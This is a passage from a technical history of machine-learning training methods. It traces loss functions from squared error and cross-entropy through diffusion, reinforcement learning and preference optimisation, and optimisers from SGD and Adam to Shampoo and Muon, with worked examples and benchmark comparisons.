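Early neural networks generally used squared error as their loss and later ones cross-entropy, but researchers were already using cross-entropy before the 1986 paper on backpropagation appeared. The Boltzmann machine's learning procedure, which dates from 1985, minimises a quantity that differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, as Hinton's survey points out. Researchers proposed cross-entropy for backpropagation networks within about a year of the 1986 paper. *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, which Bridle wrote for a 1989 conference, cites a June 1987 report by Hinton and a July 1987 private communication from L. Gillick.

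Baum and Wilczek (1988), in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, proposed maximising the log likelihood instead of minimising an error. Their example was medical diagnosis, where the inputs are symptoms, the outputs are illnesses, and each output can naturally be read as the probability that the patient has that illness. Because a sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, people who used squared error often replaced those targets with arbitrary values such as 0.2 and 0.8. Baum and Wilczek were concerned with examples the network already gets nearly right, where the derivative of the squared error shrinks before the output gets close to its target. They thought their version was "very likely" more efficient but ran no experiment.

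*Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks* (Solla, Levin and Fleisher, 1988) compared squared error with relative entropy, which has the same gradient as cross-entropy. The networks had to decide whether a string of ten 0s and 1s contained two or three separate blocks of 1s, after training on 100 of the 792 such strings. Each hidden unit received input from between two and six neighbouring positions. Switching to relative entropy cut the average number of passes through the training set from 2,147 to 189 with six inputs per hidden unit, and from 1,995 to 593 with three. A pass takes almost the same arithmetic under either loss, so these are compute-equivalent gains of about 11 and 3. Relative entropy did not improve accuracy on unseen strings, which was 68% under both losses with six inputs per hidden unit.

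Training often failed with two inputs per unit. The new loss was four times as fast among successful runs, but the average times over all runs were practically equal (1,447 and 1,445 passes).

Solla and colleagues explained the speed-up by the steepness of the loss. Watrous (1992), in *A Comparison between Squared Error and Relative Entropy Metrics*, objected that steepness alone proves little. If one loss were five times the other, it would be five times as steep, but dividing its learning rate by five would make the two training runs identical. Watrous repeated the experiment and found that the best learning rate was about 1.0 for squared error and 0.2 for relative entropy. Solla and colleagues had used 0.25 and 0.125, so they had run squared error at about a quarter of its best rate and relative entropy at more than half.

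Watrous then did 200 runs with an optimiser that sets the step size automatically, and relative entropy was no faster. Squared error gave higher average accuracy on the training strings at every width. But 4 of the 100 relative-entropy runs quickly reached a perfect fit to the training strings, while none of the squared-error runs met the stopping criterion for that loss. Watrous suggested that the real difference was that relative entropy penalises extreme errors more heavily, which fits the table above. With the step size set automatically for both losses, the eleven-fold gain disappeared, leaving relative entropy with only a slightly better chance of reaching a good solution. Many later claims about new training methods also depend on how well researchers tuned the older method's learning rate.

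Hinton's survey argues that cross-entropy handles confident mistakes better than squared error. If an output that should be 1 rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the squared error barely changes (from 0.9998 to 0.998), while the cross-entropy drops from 13.3 to 10.0 bits. Hinton credited Steven Nowlan with the cancellation that leaves only p − y in the gradient.

Those papers mostly treated each output as a separate yes-or-no question. A digit reader has ten outputs, of which exactly one should be on, and ten separate sigmoids need not add up to 1. Bridle's solution was to exponentiate the logits and divide by the total:

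pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Bridle named this function softmax because it is a smooth version of picking the largest value. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the second class is the right one, the derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the three logits are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090, again the outputs minus the targets. Bridle called softmax and cross-entropy "natural partners". The softmax formula was the Boltzmann distribution of nineteenth-century physics, and he showed that training a classifier this way is equivalent to maximum mutual information, a method speech researchers were already using. Today's language models use the same output layer and loss as Bridle's paper.

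### Squared error retested

Thirty years later, Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, asked whether the switch from squared error to cross-entropy had been worth making. They used squared error to retrain published networks for language, speech and images, including transformers. They kept the settings, except the learning rate, that earlier researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, and averaged each result over five random starts. The networks trained with squared error were at least as accurate as those trained with cross-entropy in 22 of 28 tasks.

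| Task and network | Measure | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs with the same meaning (MRPC), recurrent and convolutional network | Accuracy | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| The same task, BERT | Accuracy | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Next character in Wikipedia text (enwik8), Transformer-XL | Accuracy | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Speech (Librispeech), recurrent network | Word errors | 9.8% | 10.6% |
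| Photographs (ImageNet), ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| Photographs (ImageNet), EfficientNet | Accuracy | 74.6% | 77.0% |

Most of the other differences were a few tenths of a percentage point. Squared error needed more passes on Librispeech. With the number of passes held equal, its word error rate was 10.3%, so part of its advantage there came from extra compute.

This result is consistent with the calculation at the start of the section because Hui and Belkin had removed the softmax. Their outputs were the raw scores, so the derivative of half the squared error was the output minus the target, with no factor of p(1 − p) to shrink it. The stalling comes from combining squared error with an output unit that flattens out, not from squared error alone. Hui and Belkin also had to adjust the loss for tasks with many classes. With 1,000 classes, they set the target for the right class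 to 30 instead of 1 and gave its error 15 times the weight, because the 999 outputs with a target of 0 would otherwise outweigh it.

Later tests have not produced a clear winner either. In 2021, Simon Kornblith and colleagues compared nine losses on ImageNet. Several did slightly better than plain cross-entropy, but the networks trained with them learned features that were less useful for other image tasks. In 2024, Jesse Farebrother and colleagues tried cross-entropy for predicting future reward in games and robot control, where squared error is standard. They divided the range of possible values into bins and trained with cross-entropy over the bins. Performance improved, in some cases by a large margin. Language models have a practical reason to keep cross-entropy regardless of accuracy, because they generate text by sampling from probabilities over tens of thousands of tokens, which softmax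 supplies and raw squared-error outputs do not.

### Losses that define a new task

Squared error and cross-entropy can both be used to train a network on the same task, so a researcher can ask how much compute one saves over the other. Many later losses changed the task itself, and a new task may have no older method to measure a compute-equivalent gain against.

**Next-token prediction** used an old loss in a new place. The loss for a text of T tokens is

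L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Language models are trained with ordinary cross-entropy, with the next token as the right answer. The text contains its own targets, so nobody has to label it, which made it possible to train on a large part of the internet. Around 1950, Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is, letter by letter. Hinton's 1989 survey describes the same idea for networks, with part of a sequence as the input and the next term as the desired output. He considered applying it to speech waves, and noted that nobody yet knew whether it would beat the existing linear predictors.

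Next-token prediction is still the main pretraining loss, though developers sometimes add to it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024, also learned to predict the token after the next one, and its developers found that this improved most of their benchmark scores. Such an addition can count as an efficiency gain because the task stays the same.

**Contrastive losses** teach a network which things belong together. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, has one network for images and one for captions. For a batch of N matching pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

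−ln ( e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

where τ is an adjustable constant. This is softmax and cross-entropy again, applied to the question of which of N captions goes with the image (N was 32,768). The trained model can sort photographs into categories it never had labels for, by comparing each photograph with captions such as "a photo of a dog". A close statistical ancestor is noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2010 and which fits a probability distribution by learning to tell data from noise.

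A new training task can be hard to distinguish from a more efficient one, as CLIP shows. Its developers first trained a network to write an image's exact caption. Predicting only which words the caption contained, in any order, reached the same accuracy on ImageNet categories about three times as fast, and the contrastive loss was about four times faster again. The developers used the same test for all three training tasks, so the combined speedup of about twelve-fold is measurable.

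**The adversarial game** addressed a weakness of squared error in generating images. Squared error leads a network to predict the average of the possible answers, and the average of many plausible faces is a blur. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained two networks against each other. A generator G turns random noise n into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

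average of ln D(x) + average of ln(1 − D(G(n)))

where x is a real image. The discriminator's half is logistic regression on real against generated, and the minimax form goes back to John von Neumann's game theory of 1928. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with ideal players the game ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones, and D outputs ½ for everything.

The old stalling problem also occurred here. Early in training, the discriminator easily spots the fakes, say with D = 0.01. The derivative of ln(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's logit then has magnitude 0.01, so the generator gets almost no guidance when it most needs it. The 2014 paper recommended training the generator to increase ln D instead, which makes the derivative 0.99. Training was still notoriously unstable, partly because the game has no single loss that should decrease.

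**Diffusion models** went back to squared error and largely replaced the adversarial game for generating images. Training takes an image x₀, mixes it with random noise ε, and asks the network to say what the noise was:

x = a x₀ + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

L = (ε − predicted ε)²

For a single pixel with x₀ = 2, ε = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the noisy value is 1.9. If the network predicts noise of 0.3, the loss is 0.04, and the implied original pixel is (1.9 − 0.6 × 0.3)/0.8 = 2.15. To generate an image, the computer starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise.

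It works because squared error makes a network predict the average noise given a noisy image x. Minus that average, divided by b, equals the score, which is the gradient of the distribution's log density with respect to the data and points towards more likely images. Predicting an average blurs an image made in one step, but here it gives the right direction for each of many small steps. Hyvärinen proposed fitting scores directly in 2005, Pascal Vincent connected this with removing noise in 2011, and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues drew on the physics of diffusing particles in 2015. The simple loss above dates from 2020. Several newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, use a variant called flow matching, in which the network predicts the difference between the noise and the image, also with squared error.

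### Learning from rewards

All of these losses use a known target. In a game, or a mathematics problem where only the final answer can be checked, the network instead gets a single number, the reward, after it has acted. Hinton's survey describes one solution, by Paul Munro, in which a second network learns to predict the reward from the first network's input and output. Backpropagation through the second network then shows how to change the first network's output. Some robot-control methods still do something similar. The method is less suited to language models because sampling a word is a discrete choice, which has no derivative.

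Ronald Williams, one of the three authors of the 1986 backpropagation paper, published the alternative, REINFORCE, in 1992:

gradient of average reward = average of (R − b) × gradient of ln π

R is the reward, π is the probability the network assigned to the action it took, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Actions that did better than the baseline become more likely, and the reward does not have to be differentiable. Simulation researchers had used the same identity, known as the likelihood-ratio method, since the 1960s.

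Subtracting a baseline b from the reward can reduce the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its average. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.2, set by a single logit, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Without a baseline, the estimated gradient with respect to the logit is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, for an average of 0.16. With b = 0.2, the estimates are 0.64 and 0.04, and the average is still 0.16, but the variance falls from 0.102 to 0.058.

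The average gradient here is p(1 − p), the same factor that made squared error stall. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the average gradient is 0.0099, whereas cross-entropy with a known answer gives 0.99. Trial and error therefore teaches a model little about questions it almost never gets right, which is one reason developers apply reinforcement learning after extensive pretraining.

REINFORCE is also wasteful, since each batch of attempts is good for only one update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, reuses a batch for several. It maximises the average of

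min( rA, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) A )

where r is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, A is the advantage (how much better the action did than expected), and c is a constant such as 0.2. If a good action's probability has already risen from 0.10 to 0.15, then r is 1.5, which is beyond the limit of 1.2, and the formula gives no further reason to raise it. Reweighting old samples by r is importance sampling, a technique from the Monte Carlo work of the 1940s and 1950s, and numerical analysts had long limited how far a step may go from the point where an approximation holds.

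PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from DeepSeek in 2024, does without it. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the advantage of each is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. The rewards came largely from automatic checks of mathematics and code.

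Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. For large groups, it turns the expected gradient from p(1 − p) into its square root, which is about ten times as large at p = 0.01, so difficult questions count for more. But at p = 0.01, only 7.7% of groups of eight answers contain a correct one. In the rest, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. Developers proposed several modifications in 2025. Zichen Liu and colleagues dropped the division because, they argued, it introduces a bias. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Alibaba's Qwen team computed r for a whole answer at once instead of token by token. All three modifications change a formula for an existing task, so in principle each has a compute-equivalent gain.

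### Learning from comparisons

Many qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, have no automatic check, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a score. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of such comparisons in 1952. Every item has a score s, and

probability that A beats B = σ(s_A − s_B)

where σ is the sigmoid. Ernst Zermelo had used an equivalent model for chess players in 1929. To train a reward model, developers let a network compute the scores and minimise −ln σ(s_preferred − s_rejected), which is cross-entropy on the question of which answer the person chose. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to get high scores. Paul Christiano and colleagues used the method in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula, from about 900 comparisons.

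OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models with InstructGPT in 2022, using PPO. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The comparison was about following instructions, whereas GPT-3 had been trained to continue text. The smaller model had no such advantage at predicting ordinary text, so the result does not show a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

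This procedure needs a reward model, a critic, the model in training and a frozen copy of the original, whose purpose is to stop the new model from drifting too far. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, needs only the last two. Their derivation starts from the usual goal, a high reward minus a penalty β for moving away from the original model π₀. The best possible solution has a known form, the Boltzmann distribution again:

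π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(reward/β)

Solving for the reward gives β ln(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the question. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels, and the loss becomes

−ln σ( β ln(π/π₀ for the preferred answer) − β ln(π/π₀ for the rejected answer) )

At the start of training, π equals π₀ and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the loss is 0.626. Each step of the derivation is easy, but the derivation turned a reinforcement learning problem into one that trains like an ordinary classifier.

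DPO takes less compute than PPO but doesn't always perform as well. Hamish Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general use. One likely reason is that DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, while PPO trains on new ones the model generates as it improves.

Developers now often use several of these losses in sequence. A well-documented example is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025 with its data and training code. The institute pretrained the reasoning version with next-token prediction, fine-tuned it on example answers with the same cross-entropy loss, then applied DPO and finally reinforcement learning with a modified GRPO.

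## Optimisers from gradient descent to Adam and Muon

Squared error, cross-entropy and GRPO all affect the weights through a gradient, which the optimiser turns into weight changes. Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight, although some gradients may be thousands of times larger than others. Each step also relies entirely on the latest noisy gradient.

### From Robbins and Monro to AdamW

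With w for a weight, g for its gradient and η for the learning rate, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is

w := w − ηg

Stochastic gradient descent grew out of a 1951 paper by the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro. They wanted to find the setting at which a noisy measurement has a given average, such as the drug dose that works for half of patients. Their procedure adjusts the setting a little after each measurement. They proved that it converges, under mild conditions, if the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Such steps can cover any distance, yet they shrink fast enough for the noise to average out.

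**Momentum**, which Boris Polyak published in 1964, accumulates past gradients:

m := βm + g
w := w − ηm

With β = 0.9, a constant gradient builds up in m to ten times its size, while one that flips sign at every step settles at about half its size. This helps most when the loss forms a long, narrow valley. If the valley curves 100 times as sharply across its width as along its length, gradient descent at its best learning rate takes about 345 steps to cut the error by a factor of 1,000, while momentum takes about 35. Both figures assume exact gradients and a quadratic loss. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used momentum in 1986.

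**AdaGrad**, from John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer in 2011, gives each weight its own step size:

v := v + g²
w := w − ηg / (√v + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A weight attached to a rare word seldom has a nonzero gradient, so its v stays small and its steps stay large. The drawback is that v can only grow, which shrinks later steps. Under a constant gradient, the 10,000th step is a hundredth the size of the first.

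**RMSProp** fixes this by replacing the sum with a running average, v := βv + (1 − β)g², so older gradients count for less. Hinton presented it in an online course in 2012 and never wrote a paper about it.

**Adam**, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba released in 2014, combines momentum with RMSProp:

m := β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v := β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w := w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the step number. These corrections compensate for both averages starting at zero. With the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first step would otherwise be 3.2 times too long. After correction, every weight moves by almost exactly η on the first step, whether its gradient is 100 or 0.001. Later, the step size depends on how consistent the gradients are. If a weight's gradient keeps flipping between +1 and −1, its steps shrink to about 0.05η.

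Kingma and Ba's paper included a proof that Adam converges. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues found an error in the proof. They also constructed a simple problem on which Adam converges to the wrong answer, but few people stopped using it.

**AdamW** changes how Adam handles weight decay, the habit of shrinking all weights slightly at every step so that they don't grow without limit. People used to add the shrinkage to the gradient, but Adam then divided it by √v̂ along with everything else. Of two equal weights, one with typical gradients of 10 and the other with gradients of 0.1, the first would decay a hundred times more slowly. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed in 2017 to keep the decay separate:

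w := w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

Everett and Qiu (2026) point out in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* that momentum and weight decay both determine how long an old gradient affects the weights. Momentum's averaging window is about 1/(1 − β) steps, or 10 steps for β = 0.9. For weight decay it is about 1/(ηλ), or 10,000 steps for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. Longer training favours longer windows. On a model with 51 million weights, the best window for AdamW's v grew from 20 steps to 1,280 as training became 128 times as long. β₂ sets this window, so a default value that works in a short test may be a poor choice for a long run.

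### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate η also usually changes during training, and an example with one weight shows why. Let the loss be ½w², and let each gradient equal w plus random noise with a variance of 1. With η = 0.1, w quickly approaches 0 but keeps jittering around it with a variance of 0.053. With η = 0.01, the variance is only 0.005, but w takes about ten times as many steps to get there. Starting with a high learning rate and lowering it during training gives most of the speed of the first setting and most of the reduction in variance of the second.

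Robbins and Monro's conditions allow many schedules, and 1/t turned out to shrink too fast for neural networks. Most language models have used a cosine schedule, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced in 2016. For step t of T it is

η = η_max × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

Three quarters of the way through a run, the cosine schedule has reduced the learning rate to 15% of its maximum, compared with 25% for a linear decay to zero. Large runs also begin with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero, because Adam's averages are based on very few gradients at first. A cosine schedule requires T to be fixed in advance. Warmup-stable-decay schedules, which became popular in 2024, hold the rate constant for most of the run and lower it only near the end, so a developer can wait until late in the run to decide when to stop.

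No learning-rate schedule is best in every case. Everett and Qiu found that a linear schedule beat a cosine schedule for all four optimisers they tested at the standard training length of 20 tokens per weight, but the cosine schedule did better at 8 and 32 times that length.

The effect of the decay depends on the peak learning rate. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared cosine and constant schedules for fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights. At the best peak rate, the cosine schedule gave a lower loss in all six comparisons, by 0.045 on average. At a tenth of that rate, the constant schedule was slightly better, since shrinking steps that are already too small does not help. At three times the best rate, the constant runs became unstable and finished with a loss about 2 higher.

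### Steps that use the whole matrix

Adam treats the weights of a layer as an unordered list, although they form a matrix that acts on the layer's input as a unit. A small example shows what this can lose. Take a gradient matrix G with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It multiplies the vector (1, 1) by 4 and the vector (1, −1) by 2. These two factors are its singular values. In general, any matrix can be broken down in this way into pairs of input and output directions, with a singular value for each pair:

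G = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions, those of U the output directions, and Σ holds the singular values.

Plain gradient descent moves the weights twice as far along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). Adam's first step replaces every entry of the gradient by its sign, which gives a matrix of four 1s. This matrix multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so the step does nothing along (1, −1), even though the gradient there was half as strong as along (1, 1). This happens because of the choice of coordinates. If the axes had pointed along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same gradient would have had rows (4, 0) and (0, 2), and Adam's first step would have moved the weights in both directions.

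**Shampoo**, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published in 2018, extends AdaGrad to matrices. A version of AdaGrad that tracked how the gradients of every pair of weights vary together would need 2.8 × 10¹⁴ numbers for a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Shampoo makes do with one matrix for the rows and one for the columns, 34 million numbers in all:

L := L + GGᵀ
R := R + GᵀG
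W := W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

In the example, L has eigenvalues 16 and 4 after one step. L^(−1/4) multiplies the first direction by 1/2 and the second by about 0.71, and R^(−1/4) does the same from the other side. The singular values become 4 × ½ × ½ = 1 and 2 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 1, so Shampoo's first step is the identity matrix, which treats the two directions equally.

However, computing these matrix powers takes work that grows with the cube of the layer's width, and the result can be unstable. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, describe two common remedies. One splits the weight matrix into blocks and handles each separately. The other, called grafting, keeps the direction of Shampoo's step but takes its length from an optimiser such as Adam. Shi and Iwasaki (2025), two researchers at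 Meta, list extra memory, extra computation and complicated operations as Shampoo's drawbacks, and report that both Google and Meta use Shampoo-like methods.

**SOAP**, introduced by Nikhil Vyas and colleagues in 2024, uses Shampoo's two matrices only to choose the coordinates. It rotates the gradient into those coordinates, runs Adam, and rotates the result back. In the example, this means taking the sign of each entry in the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 2), which again gives the identity.

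### Muon

Muon gets the same effect with much less machinery. Keller Jordan, who developed it with several others in 2024 while competing to train small networks quickly, dropped Shampoo's running matrices altogether. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, the update is

M := βM + G
W := W − η × orthogonalise(M)

M is ordinary momentum, stored as a matrix. Orthogonalising M keeps its singular vectors and sets every singular value to 1, which turns M = UΣVᵀ into UVᵀ. This is the closest semi-orthogonal matrix to M, meaning one whose rows or columns all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If M = G, as on the first step, the example again gives the identity.

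Muon applies only to the matrices inside the network. Adam usually handles the biases, the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the output layer. Muon stores one number per weight, while Adam stores two.

Computing UΣVᵀ at every step would be slow. Muon relies instead on a Newton-Schulz iteration, which consists entirely of matrix multiplications, the operation that graphics processors do best. The simplest version first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which ensures that no singular value exceeds 1. It then repeats

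X := 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

This does not change the directions, but it changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. In the example, the singular values start at 4/√20 and 2/√20, or about 0.894 and 0.447.

| Iteration | First singular value | Second singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Very small singular values grow by only about 50% with each iteration of the simple formula, so Muon applies a steeper one, 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵, five times. This raises a singular value of 0.001 to 0.47, compared with only 0.008 after five iterations of the simple formula. The steeper formula is less accurate because it doesn't converge to 1. In the example, the singular values end at 0.69 and 1.11, and the direction with the weaker gradient now gets the bigger step.

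### Steepest descent, measured differently

Muon's step can also be interpreted as steepest descent, which picks the step of a given size that most reduces the loss. The best step depends on how size is measured. For a small step S, the reduction is roughly the sum of the products of matching entries of G and S. If size means the square root of the sum of squared entries, the best S is a multiple of G, as in ordinary gradient descent. If size means the largest absolute value of any entry, the best S consists of the signs of G, as in Adam's first step. If size means the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, the best S is UVᵀ, as in Muon.

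The table scales all three steps to a spectral norm of 1.

| Step | Rows | Reduction in the loss, to first order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.75, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75) | 5 |
| Signs (Adam's first step) | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | 4 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 6 |

The spectral norm is a sensible measure of a step's size for a layer because it bounds how much the step can change the layer's output for any input of a given length. This does not prove that Muon is better at training real networks, since each of the three methods is best under its own measure of size.

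Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon*, proved that Muon has an advantage on two simplified problems. One was to reconstruct a matrix as the product of a smaller matrix and its transpose. The number of steps gradient descent needs grows with the condition number, the ratio of the target's largest to smallest non-zero eigenvalue. In some cases, sign descent, their simplified stand-in for Adam, needs at least a quarter as many steps as the condition number, or about 250 steps for a condition number of 1,000. The number of steps Muon needs does not depend on the condition number. The proof assumes exact orthogonalisation and no momentum or noise.

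Exact orthogonalisation cannot fully explain Muon's success. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* compared how evenly different optimisers treat the singular directions. Muon's singular values were almost exactly 1, while SOAP's had a spread of about 2 to 3 and Adam's around 12. Performance did not simply follow how accurately each optimiser orthogonalised.

All the mathematics in Muon is decades old. Eugenio Beltrami and Camille Jordan found the singular value decomposition in the 1870s. UVᵀ is one factor of the polar decomposition, which Léon Autonne described in 1902, and Ky Fan and Alan Hoffman proved in 1955 that this factor is the closest orthogonal matrix to the original. Günther Schulz published his iteration for inverting matrices in 1933, and numerical analysts had adapted it to orthogonalisation by the early 1970s. Researchers had also orthogonalised gradients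 in neural networks before Muon, and Ma and colleagues cite papers by David Carlson and others from 2015 and one by Mark Tuddenham and colleagues from 2022.

### Is Muon Shampoo?

Rohan Anil (2026), who had worked for years on making Shampoo practical for large networks, referred in a post that June to the "Shampoo family (renamed to Muon and friends)". According to Ma and colleagues, Jordan had already noted in the original write-up of Muon that its update can be read as an approximate form of Shampoo.

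Without momentum, Muon and Shampoo make identical updates on the first step, as the example showed, but differ on the second. If the next gradient has the same directions but is a tenth as large, Muon without momentum takes the same full step again, because it discards the size of the gradient. Shampoo's step is only about a tenth as long, because its L and R still contain the first gradient. Muon also avoids the fractional matrix powers, the most troublesome part of Shampoo. So Anil has a good case about where the idea came from, but "renamed" understates the simplification, which is a large part of why people adopted Muon.

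One track of Jordan's training contest is suited to comparing Muon and Shampoo. According to the AI company Prime Intellect, the model, data and architecture are fixed, and entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. Slow steps carry no penalty, which removes Muon's main practical advantage over Shampoo. Muon is the reference method, and better settings alone have cut its total from 3,325 steps to 3,250, so beating the old figure by 2% would not show that a rival optimiser is better.

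### How much faster?

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claim in the repository for *Muon* that it improves sample efficiency by over 30% and adds less than 3% to running time. In 2025 Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported a larger gain. In tests on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion weights, they found that AdamW needed about twice as much compute to match Muon.

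Many other optimisers have been claimed to double training speed. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) traced much of the claimed gain to weak baselines. Several of the earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a model of 100 million weights up to twice as fast. A new optimiser no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast if its inventors had tuned its learning rate but not AdamW's. Watrous had made the same complaint about loss functions in 1992.

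Giving both optimisers the same settings is also unfair, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, an optimiser that uses only the signs of its momentum. Stopping a comparison early can also favour the wrong optimiser, because the two loss curves can cross several times while the learning rate comes down.

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, trained on 20 to 160 tokens per weight. For models of up to 520 million weights, they tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time, repeating until nothing improved. They then measured how many tokens AdamW needed to match the loss each alternative reached, and found that it needed at most 1.4 times as many. Alternatives that adjust each weight separately performed similarly to AdamW. On the smaller models, AdamW needed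 about 1.3 times as many tokens as Muon, SOAP and a similar method called Kron, but at 1.2 billion weights the ratio fell to about 1.1.

That decline would matter a lot if it continued, because frontier models are hundreds of times larger. But Wen and colleagues could not run a full search at 1.2 billion weights, so they extrapolated the settings from smaller models. Qiu and colleagues think this kind of extrapolation explains the decline. They derived rules for how each optimiser's learning rate and weight decay should change with model size, and with these rules Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, the gain quickly vanished.

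Everett and Qiu varied the length of training instead. They trained models of 51 to 253 million weights on up to 256 times the standard number of tokens, and searched for the learning rate separately in every case. Muon's gain was between 1.4 and 1.7 at most lengths, with no clear trend. SOAP's was 1.3 to 1.7, rising to about 1.9 in one of the longest runs.

| Study | Weights | Tokens per weight | Settings for the larger models | Muon's gain over AdamW |
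|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 400 million to 1.5 billion | About 20 | Step size matched to AdamW's | About 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 20 to 160 | Extrapolated from smaller models | Up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | Compute-optimal | Derived scaling rules | About 1.4 |
| Everett and Qiu | 51 to 253 million | 20 to 5,120 | Learning rate tuned every time | 1.4 to 1.7 |

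These disagreements are smaller than they look, because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. On the same assumption, a gain of 1.1 and one of 1.4 differ by 1.2% in loss, which a slightly wrong learning rate could easily produce.

The best estimate seems to be a gain of about 1.4 for models of around a billion weights, since Qiu and colleagues could make the gain disappear by getting the settings wrong. But Shikai Qiu co-wrote the last two studies in the table, so they are not fully independent, and the last covers only models of up to 253 million weights. For *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA trained larger models, with several billion weights, on trillions of tokens and found that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. The advantage was clearest with very large batches of up to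 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse while the other two held up.

Small batches can reverse the ranking. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models to compare eleven methods. AdEMAMix, a version of AdamW with a second, slower momentum average, often did best. At 720 million weights, it and MARS, which reduces the noise in the gradient, beat Muon and SOAP. Wen and colleagues, who used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, attribute much of the difference in rankings to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of roughly 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, where noise is the main problem and extra averaging helps.

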